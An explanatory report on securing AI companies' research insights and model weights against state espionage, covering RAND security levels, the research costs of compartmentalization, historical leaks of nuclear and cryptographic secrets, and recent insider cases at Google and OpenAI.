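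At ISL4, by contrast, the systems that run the most sensitive work have no connection to the internet, and research rooms have no Wi-Fi. Staff leave their phones outside and may have their bags searched on the way out. They can work remotely only from approved, fixed offices. The employer vets their publications, approves their foreign travel, and compares building-entry records with their travel and communications. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. People in the most privileged jobs also have to take holidays, partly so that their stand-ins can notice anything odd.

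At ISL5, work on the protected insights happens only in isolated sites, built to the standard American intelligence agencies use for some of their most sensitive information. Staff may not discuss the work anywhere else, even with each other. They need government clearance or something equivalent from a single country, so a company with foreign researchers would have to keep them away from its best ideas. Travel is restricted, and forbidden for some roles or destinations. Employees may have to live on the site or next to it. The company buys equipment for different projects from different suppliers, so one tampered product does not expose everything. It follows these rules even when they prevent staff from fixing an urgent fault.

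Even then, the researchers are cautious. They write that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but that an ISL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The ISL5 wording describes what a company could reasonably assert, and it covers only most operations. If such a system stopped four in five attempts, there would still be about an even chance that at least one of three independent attempts would succeed.

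### What secrecy does to research

The main principle behind the higher levels is compartmentalization, which means that each person knows only what their work requires. A spy in one compartment then learns little about the others, so an intelligence service has to mount a separate operation against each.

The 2026 study illustrates the drawback with an imaginary company. One team has found a recipe for training models with much less compute than competitors use. Dr. Chen, on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

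Without compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. She gets her answer almost at once, but anyone who has broken into one of their accounts can read the recipe too. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At ISL3, an authorised colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques themselves, and a monitored channel records the transfer. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.

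At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who are not cleared to see the technical content. Two researchers write an answer, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it by hand on a storage device under a rule that two people must always be present. If the answer raises another question, she has to start again.

Besides the delay, Dr. Chen may miss connections because she sees only the details that the summary's writer guessed would matter to her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes ISL5's ban on working across the top compartments particularly difficult. Safety work has the same problem, because someone investigating why a model behaves strangely may need to know exactly how its makers trained it.

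The researchers do not estimate how much strict secrecy would slow research, although the case for secrecy depends on it. Suppose a company is 12 months ahead of its rival, and strict secrecy slows its research by a quarter. Over the next two years, it would make as much progress as it would previously have made in 18 months. If the rival made 24 months' worth, the lead would shrink to six months without any theft. On these invented figures, secrecy would be worthwhile only if it prevented thefts that would have shortened the lead by more than six months.

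Compartments are also hard to combine with AI-assisted research. ISL4 rules out coding assistants that run on another company's servers. A frontier developer can use its own model instead, but a model trained on every team's code contains more than any employee is supposed to see. The company might need a separate assistant for each compartment, and each would be less useful than one trained on all the code.

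### How much it helps to tell fewer people

A simple calculation shows why security specialists want to limit the number of people who know a secret. Let *p* be the chance that one person leaks it in a year, *n* the number of people who know it and *t* the number of years. If every person carries the same risk and the risks are independent, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

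The term in brackets is the chance that one person keeps the secret for one year. Multiplying together one such term for each person in each year gives the chance that everyone keeps the secret throughout, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one person leaks it.

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it each year, a secret known to 500 people has about a 63 percent chance of leaking within two years. If only 20 people know it, the chance is about 4 percent. The 0.1 percent rate is an illustrative assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate at AI companies.

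| People who know | Yearly chance that each leaks | Chance of a leak within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 64% |

The second row shows the effect if better vetting and training made everyone ten times more reliable. That would help almost as much as cutting the group to 20, and the other 480 people could keep using the insight.

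The last row shows how the calculation can mislead. An intelligence service chooses its targets. If it had been spreading its efforts over 500 people and now concentrates them on 20, each of the 20 might face 25 times the risk, and the smaller group would bring no benefit. The actual benefit is probably somewhere between zero and what it would be if each person's risk stayed the same. Some benefit is likely because a company can watch over and support 20 people much better than 500, and because much of the risk comes from carelessness, which falls when fewer people know.

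Some people are also more likely to leak than others. If one member of the group of 20 is in serious debt and has a 20 percent chance of selling the secret each year, the chance of a leak within two years rises from 4 percent to about 38 percent. The risks aren't independent either. Everyone in the group may read the recipe on the same server, so a single break-in could expose it however trustworthy they are. Resignations don't reduce the number of people who know the secret, because former employees remember it. Even so, the formula supports the modest conclusion that a secret hundreds of people need for their daily work is unlikely to last for years unless nearly all of them are extremely reliable.

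### Why weights are easier to lock up

For its 2024 study of weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 routes of attack and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker. Weights are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets in one important respect, because a company can keep them on a few servers and let staff use the model without being able to copy the file. From SL2 upwards, no copies may sit on laptops. There is no comparable rule for an insight, because the people who use it remember it. RAND left a model's design out of the study partly for this reason, noting that it was much smaller than the weights and that many more people needed to know it.

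Large weight files are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion weights, fills about 3 terabytes if each weight takes up one byte. If the only connection out of the building carried 100 kilobytes a second, copying the file would take nearly a year, while a page describing an algorithmic insight would take a fraction of a second. In 2024, experts still disagreed about limits on outgoing bandwidth. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Experts also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens.

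Despite these advantages, RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from the national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with security staff from AI companies and former government officials. They want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Their design puts the weights in windowless, shielded buildings on a network with no outside connections, and two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

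The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection between two such sites against a leading state. If no one can, training one model across several sites may become impractical. The draft also notes that chipmakers' current security features are not designed to withstand physical attacks on the chip.

ISL5 protection for insights requires SL5 protection for weights as a starting point. A company that cannot reach SL5 therefore cannot reach ISL5, however carefully it divides up its research.

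Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose AI is close to doing AI research without human help. Such a company might find its insights easier to protect, since fewer people would need to understand them. But its weights would become far more valuable to a thief, who could use the copied system to produce new insights as well as apply existing ones, if he had the compute to run it.

### Where the experts agreed and where they split

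The experts in the 2026 study agreed that employees and human intelligence are among the main risks and that compartmentalization is essential for protecting insights. The 32 experts interviewed for the 2024 study also generally agreed that insiders were a major danger, though only two of them specialized in insider threats. The 2026 finding about employees and human intelligence is therefore probably not just due to the three human intelligence specialists in its group of 20. Experts in both studies also largely agreed on the measures for the lowest two levels.

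Some participants with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against a state. Each group may have been recommending what it knew best, but the intelligence specialists may also have seen operations that the others had not. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, published evidence cannot settle the disagreement, and anyone outside government has to decide how far to trust experts who cannot share their evidence.

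Those who wanted strict security and those who worried about productivity mostly agreed that strict security would slow research a great deal and that a company would need it to stop a state. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the slowdown. A company that expects rivals to discover its best ideas within months has little reason to move its researchers into guarded compounds. One that believes it is about to automate AI research may think differently, but isolated buildings and vetting systems take years to set up, so it would have to begin before it was sure.

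The experts consulted in 2024 disagreed most about whether the strongest attackers could be stopped. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Because they disagreed so widely, nobody can say with confidence whether even the full set of ISL5 measures would keep an insight from China's best operatives.

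### What companies cannot do alone

A company can build a shielded room, but it lacks a government's powers to investigate the people who work in it. To make up for this, Thiergart and colleagues propose interviews with employees and their references, continuous monitoring, and two-person rules, but they leave open whether private vetting can be good enough. Leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against insiders who work with a state's intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

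Government help could also mean warning companies about specific threats, paying for protection that makes no commercial sense, or threatening the thief. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere which steps mattered most for AI security. The participants gave the top rank to a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Several of the researchers also worked on the RAND studies, and three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. Irregular could profit from some of the other recommendations, but it has no obvious commercial stake in the deterrence strategy.

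The threat of punishment can deter a state from stealing secrets even when defences are imperfect, but the victim has to discover the theft and identify who was responsible. This is difficult when hackers copy a file, and harder when a researcher reveals an idea over dinner. The company may never find out that the idea leaked, and a Chinese laboratory that later uses it can plausibly claim to have thought of it independently.

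## How well states have kept technical secrets in the past

In the cases historians know about, states have seldom kept an important technical idea from a capable rival for more than a few years. Sometimes a spy passed the idea on, and sometimes outsiders thought of it themselves. These cases are a skewed sample, because nobody can count the secrets that never came out.

| Secret | Who knew | How the owners isolated it | How others got it | How long the advantage lasted |
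|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon's usefulness in reactors (1940) | A few American physicists | Agreed not to publish | German physicists never did | Until the war ended |
| Atomic bomb (1945) | About 500,000 workers, few of whom knew the purpose | Guarded sites, passes, divided knowledge | Insiders spied for the Soviet Union | Four years |
| Hydrogen bomb design (1951) | Weapons scientists | Much the same | Soviet physicists probably worked it out | About three years |
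| Public-key cryptography (1970–74) | A small group of British government mathematicians | Classified internal papers | University researchers worked it out | Two to six years |
| Differential cryptanalysis (1974) | An IBM team and the NSA | Company and agency silence | University researchers worked it out | About 16 years |
| The NSA's EternalBlue hacking tool | Unknown | Classified networks | An unidentified group published it in 2017 | Reportedly about five years |

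### Physicists who stopped publishing

The first people to keep nuclear secrets were physicists acting on their own. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use such a reaction to build a bomb, and he asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing their measurements. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, shows from letters and interviews that he nearly succeeded. Leading physicists in America and Britain were willing, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

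A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, went better. A reactor needs a material, called a moderator, that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found at Columbia University that carbon would work. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd, but he withheld the measurement at a senior colleague's request. German physicists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. By the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had also persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones.

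The silence also misled an ally, as the British came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice. And it alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that recent American, British and German journals did not mention fission and correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet project, as Pais (1990) recounts in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*. The letter may not have changed much, because Soviet intelligence already had reports from Britain. Flerov also learned from the silence only that others were interested, whereas the carbon figure would have helped him build a reactor.

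### Half a million workers and a handful of spies

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to keep its secret among far more people. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found personnel records showing 125,310 employees at the peak in 1944. People left so often that he puts the total by August 1945 at about 485,000. Most of them built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and they could do so without knowing what the product was for. One man who asked at his job interview what he would be working on learned only that it was secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*

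Dividing up knowledge was harder at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to limit what each scientist knew, but the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they talk freely among themselves. Under their compromise, described in the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, scientists could attend a weekly meeting about the laboratory's work, but technicians could not. Groves also forbade discussion of the other sites' production schedules, although Los Alamos needed to know them. To stop information leaving, the army fenced in the whole community, read private letters, monitored long-distance calls and restricted travel, much as RAND's ISL5 would today. Patrols still found about 30 unsecured documents a week.

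None of this could stop a scientist who was entitled to the information and wanted to pass it on. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a team of British scientists. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, volunteered to spy for the Soviets that November. Fuchs, Hall and the army machinist David Greenglass spied there at the same time without knowing about one another, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. A fourth spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, says Los Alamos National Laboratory.

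Wellerstein's figures suggest that Los Alamos had at most about 2,000 staff. Four spies among 2,000 people over two and a half years is a rate of about 0.08 percent a year, close to the 0.1 percent assumed in the earlier calculation about leaks. His staff figures appear to leave out soldiers such as Greenglass, so the true rate may have been lower, unless other spies went unidentified.

The same precautions did keep the secret from Germany and Japan. American authorities quickly caught most German spies, and none got into the project. The Soviet Union did better mainly because many educated Americans and Britons sympathised with communism, and most of its sources volunteered out of conviction. The Department of Energy thinks that, with so many sympathisers, the project could hardly have kept Soviet spies out.

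Manhattan Project investigators looked into more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An internal history written in 1944 concluded that prompt action had stopped spies from obtaining any substantial amount of information, as Aftergood (2014) reports in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

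The project's owners found out how wrong this was when American codebreakers read wartime Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, eight years after he had begun spying and five months after the first Soviet atomic test. Hall never faced trial, because prosecutors would have had to reveal the codebreaking in court.

### How much time the spies saved

The bomb that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was almost identical in design to the first American one. Historians agree that espionage helped, but not on how much. The Department of Energy estimates that it sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history, thinks that Soviet scientists could have built one without it by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubts that espionage saved them any time,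 because they checked the stolen material so laboriously, but he accepts that it spared them much uncertainty.

The Soviets had reasons to check the stolen information. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who took over the project, trusted neither his spies nor his scientists. When a British report on the bomb reached Moscow in 1941, Beria suspected a trap. Soviet secrecy also made the stolen American secrets less useful, because Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, could show the papers to very few colleagues. Many of the others came to admire his scientific intuition, not knowing that it came from stolen papers.

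Two delays also limited the benefit, since better bomb drawings could not have shortened either. The first was in finding uranium. Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get theirs. They found large deposits in East Germany in 1946. The second delay came later, when they had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year.

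Still, Holloway's interview contains a good reason to think the saving was substantial. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, but Soviet plants produced no such uranium until 1951. Plutonium was available sooner but needed a more difficult design, called implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of the metal from all sides. Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of an implosion bomb. He also reported that plutonium nuclei sometimes split by themselves, which Soviet physicists couldn't have measured because they had no samples. Without his help they would have had to work out implosion alone or wait for the uranium, so a saving of about two years is plausible. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Kurchatov wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research".

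Most American experts overestimated the country's lead in nuclear weapons, and the United States made plans on that basis for four years. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet test, but the test took place less than a year after the estimate. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew more than anyone about the uranium shortage and Soviet espionage, but he seems not to have allowed for the espionage at all. Secrecy also stopped agencies from combining what they knew.

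### The general outline or the technical detail

Days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, let Smyth explain the basic science and identify which ways of producing bomb material had worked, but withheld the details of the bomb and the plants. He expected the outline to come out anyway because there were so many former employees and curious journalists, and he thought a single official account would show everyone what they could discuss.

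His critics thought the outline was exactly what a rival needed. A country that knows which methods worked can avoid spending years and fortunes on the others, and can work out the details itself. Soviet publishers soon issued a careful Russian translation. It included a sentence that American officials had removed from their second edition, which described how a build-up of waste products had almost stopped the plutonium reactors from working. An American physicist who compared the versions in 1948 concluded that Soviet experts had read the report extremely closely. The deletion may have drawn their attention to the problem.

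Outsiders could work out secret details from the outline. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had not worked on the bomb, studied the report in a series of seminars and submitted a book on the subject in 1946. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the manuscript discussed implosion, then one of the project's most sensitive secrets, and the physicists agreed to remove that part before the book appeared in 1948.

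*Red Cloud at Dawn* largely sides with the critics. But both sides were discussing technical information, and the most valuable fact was that the bomb worked, which the United States could not keep secret once it had used one. Moscow had known from British documents since 1941 that a bomb was feasible and had done little about it. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, Holloway says.

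As an engineer, Groves believed instead that the real secret was how to organise the industry, and he expected the war-damaged Soviet economy to struggle with it. Gordin says Groves was right about the obstacles but failed to foresee that Stalin would force the whole economy to serve the project, regardless of the harm to civilians.

### Ideas that outsiders found for themselves

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion by fusing light nuclei. Fuchs had given the Soviets a poor early American design. Oppenheimer told Pais he hoped Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about it, since that would set them back several years. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked in 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison. Soviet physicists reached an equivalent design about three years later.

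Some people suspect another leak. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how several Russians could all have had an idea that the physicist Hans Bethe called "a stroke of genius". Holloway thinks they came up with it themselves. In November 1955, just before they tested the design, the project's leaders wrote to the government that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it, though they suspected so from the size of the American explosions. If they had stolen the design, they would have known. In 1948, Moscow had set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs and shown the Fuchs material to only one. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with a different workable design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

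Even so, the Soviet physicists knew that a rival was ahead of them and roughly how powerful its bombs were. The inventors of public-key cryptography had no such hints. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to share a secret key beforehand, for instance by courier. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, argued in two classified papers that this step was unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

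Williamson's method is short enough to show with small numbers. Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23.

1. Ann secretly picks 7. She multiplies seven 5s together, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 17.
2. Ben secretly picks 3. He does the same with three 5s and sends Ann the remainder, 10.
3. Ann multiplies seven 10s together, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14.
4. Ben multiplies three 17s together, divides by 23 and also gets 14.

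Both now have the key, 14, although neither has sent it. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10. He could find the secret choices by trial and error with numbers this small, but an ordinary computer would take far too long if the numbers had hundreds of digits.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published essentially the same method in 1976. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which closely resembles Cocks's method. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work. GCHQ began releasing its papers only in December 1997, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* says they showed "astonishing parallelism" with the open research. GCHQ had kept its work secret throughout, but it was only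 two years ahead of Diffie and Hellman and four years ahead of RSA.

Ellis himself had started from an earlier American idea, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In that idea, the receiver of a message disguises it, rather than the sender. The US government had classified the idea, but GCHQ learned of it anyway.

Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. An analyst encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce give clues to the key. IBM researchers discovered the technique in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. The NSA, which apparently knew the technique already, asked them to keep quiet. Eli Biham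 and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about it and kept it secret.

The cipher's design was public, and Biham and Shamir found that it resisted the attack surprisingly well and that small changes made it much weaker. This suggested that its designers had known about the attack. The secret probably lasted 16 years because so few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s. When many capable people work on a problem, one of them is likely to find the answer sooner.

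### How the intelligence agencies lost their own secrets

Modern intelligence agencies vet their staff, keep their secrets on closed networks and can have leakers sent to prison, but they have still lost large numbers of secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's access to NSA systems in Hawaii, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance. A congressional committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents.

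Starting in August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools it had somehow obtained from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Within weeks of its publication in April 2017, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an NSA attack it had observed, which would mean the NSA exposed the tools by using them.

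In 2016, a CIA software developer named Joshua Schulte copied the agency's hacking tools and sent them to WikiLeaks. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the material about a year later. An internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had not separated its most sensitive tools from one another. According to the review, if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

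Vetting people produces sensitive records that can themselves be stolen. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks for most US government jobs, disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The files listed applicants' debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which could help an intelligence service decide whom to approach.

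These cases show that an agency can have serious security rules and still make basic mistakes, and that a single person with broad access can defeat those rules. They can't be used to estimate how often secrecy fails, because the agencies' successes mostly stay hidden.

### What carries over to AI

Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, give the Manhattan Project as an example of security that failed despite very high stakes. The project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, but it did keep them from Germany and Japan.

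Some AI ideas can be stated as briefly as the ones GCHQ guarded, and many more people are looking for them. Thousands of researchers in the United States, China and elsewhere work on much the same problems, so they will probably rediscover each other's ideas in months more often than in years. Using or releasing a technology also shows rivals that it is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima showed Stalin and the release of OpenAI's o1 showed DeepSeek.

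The workforces also differ in ways that make AI secrets harder to keep. The Manhattan Project lost workers constantly, but most of those who left knew little, unlike the researchers who move between AI companies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the project's official history says that people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to soldiers at the front. In 1943 the project also had several Berkeley physicists drafted after Soviet agents approached them, to move them away from sensitive work. A private company can't draft its staff or read their letters, and they may feel no such loyalty to their employer.

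The need for materials delays the use of stolen secrets less in AI than it did with the bomb. Even with Fuchs's drawings, the Soviet Union needed four years to find uranium and build the plants. AI requires advanced chips, but Chinese companies already have enough to use a stolen insight in their next training run. The insight would probably be obsolete by the time the victim discovered the theft, which took eight years in Fuchs's case.

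China is also unlikely to find as many volunteers in American laboratories as the Soviet Union did, since China's ideology attracts few followers there. It would have to rely more on money, national loyalty or pressure on relatives. The United States has reason to be careful about responding to this risk by excluding researchers born in China. In the 1950s it deported Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist, over unproven suspicions that he was disloyal, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

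## How governments and AI companies protect AI secrets today

In 2024, American AI companies guarded their secrets about as well as ordinary technology start-ups did. That year, Google DeepMind published a security scale from 0 to 4 and rated itself 0. Aschenbrenner pointed this out in *Situational Awareness*, though he thought DeepMind's security might still be the best in the industry. He wrote that thousands of people at the companies knew the most important secrets, that almost nobody checked their backgrounds, and that a visitor could pick up technical ideas at San Francisco parties. The investor Marc Andreessen assumed that China was downloading all the companies' research every night, though he had no proof.

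### What the companies have claimed since

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing traffic made the weights slow to copy because they are so large. Anthropic said these controls should stop criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, which corresponds roughly to OC3 on RAND's scale. It did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

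OpenAI also tightened its security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had taken sensitive systems offline, installed fingerprint scanners and told staff to discuss certain projects only with colleagues who already knew about them. Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in its revised 2025 framework to recommend how well the whole industry should protect models with particular abilities. These are recommendations for the future, so they reveal little about Google's own defences.

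Security has improved since 2024, at least on paper. But none of these companies claimed it could withstand a top-priority operation by a state, and Anthropic's controls mainly protect weights. OpenAI's limits on conversation are closer to what RAND recommends for protecting algorithmic insights. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that these companies handle technology vital to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors.

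### How an engineer copied Google's files

Google had many precautions in place when Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began copying its files in May 2022. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists guards, cameras, restricted areas and a system that logged file transfers. Only staff who needed certain secrets for their jobs could see them. Software also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Several of these measures would fall at RAND's second or third security level.

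Ding was authorized to see the secrets because he worked on software that ran AI jobs on Google's graphics chips. He pasted text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, and in just under a year he took more than 500 files.

Soon after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and helped Rongshu look for investors. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large numbers of AI chips. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the Google office to make it look as though he was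 at work.

Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the 500 earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, according to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, and only then checked his records and found the earlier uploads. Some of the evidence had been in Google's logs for 19 months. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

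According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen files described Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not mention model weights or training recipes. A rival could have used the software designs fairly soon but would have needed an advanced chip factory to copy the chips.

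### How the case against Ding ended

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Prosecutors pointed out that he had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China reach the international level in computing power.

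In August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

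Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received a total of one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

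The US government then used a law that did not require it to prove a link with the Chinese government. In October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that had backed Zhisuan. The law applies to foreigners who carry out or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in the five entities.

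When an engineer stole from Google, the company caught the last upload by itself but needed a tip to discover the rest. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is therefore only partly right to credit Google with detecting the theft. It is worrying that a thief whom a judge considered feeble could continue for a year at a company with comparatively good security.

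### Thefts that nobody notices

In the latest case, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, with planting it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in that room often discussed unpublished research and strategy. An encrypted recorder can capture short ideas that never appear in a stolen file.

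Alfozan has not been convicted. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country after his arrest. Prosecutors have not said what he meant to do with the recordings. His lawyers say he booked family tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging because the couple planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026).

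Nobody can tell from public cases how common such thefts are, because nobody knows what proportion companies discover. Two known cases suggest about four thefts in total if companies discover half of them, but about 100 if they discover one in 50. The thefts that are discovered are probably also the clumsier ones. Ding pitched his company at an investor conference, and the recorder was behind a television where someone could find it.

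Neither case shows that the Chinese state has stolen secrets from an AI company. In one, the judge found no proof that it had, and the other involves alleged links to Saudi Arabia. The lack of proof is weak evidence of Chinese restraint, because a skilled intelligence service's operations are the least likely to end in court.

### What a government can add

When Google became suspicious of Ding, it asked him to sign a statement. The FBI obtained warrants and searched his accounts. Aschenbrenner lists other powers that governments have and companies lack: they can vet people thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack.

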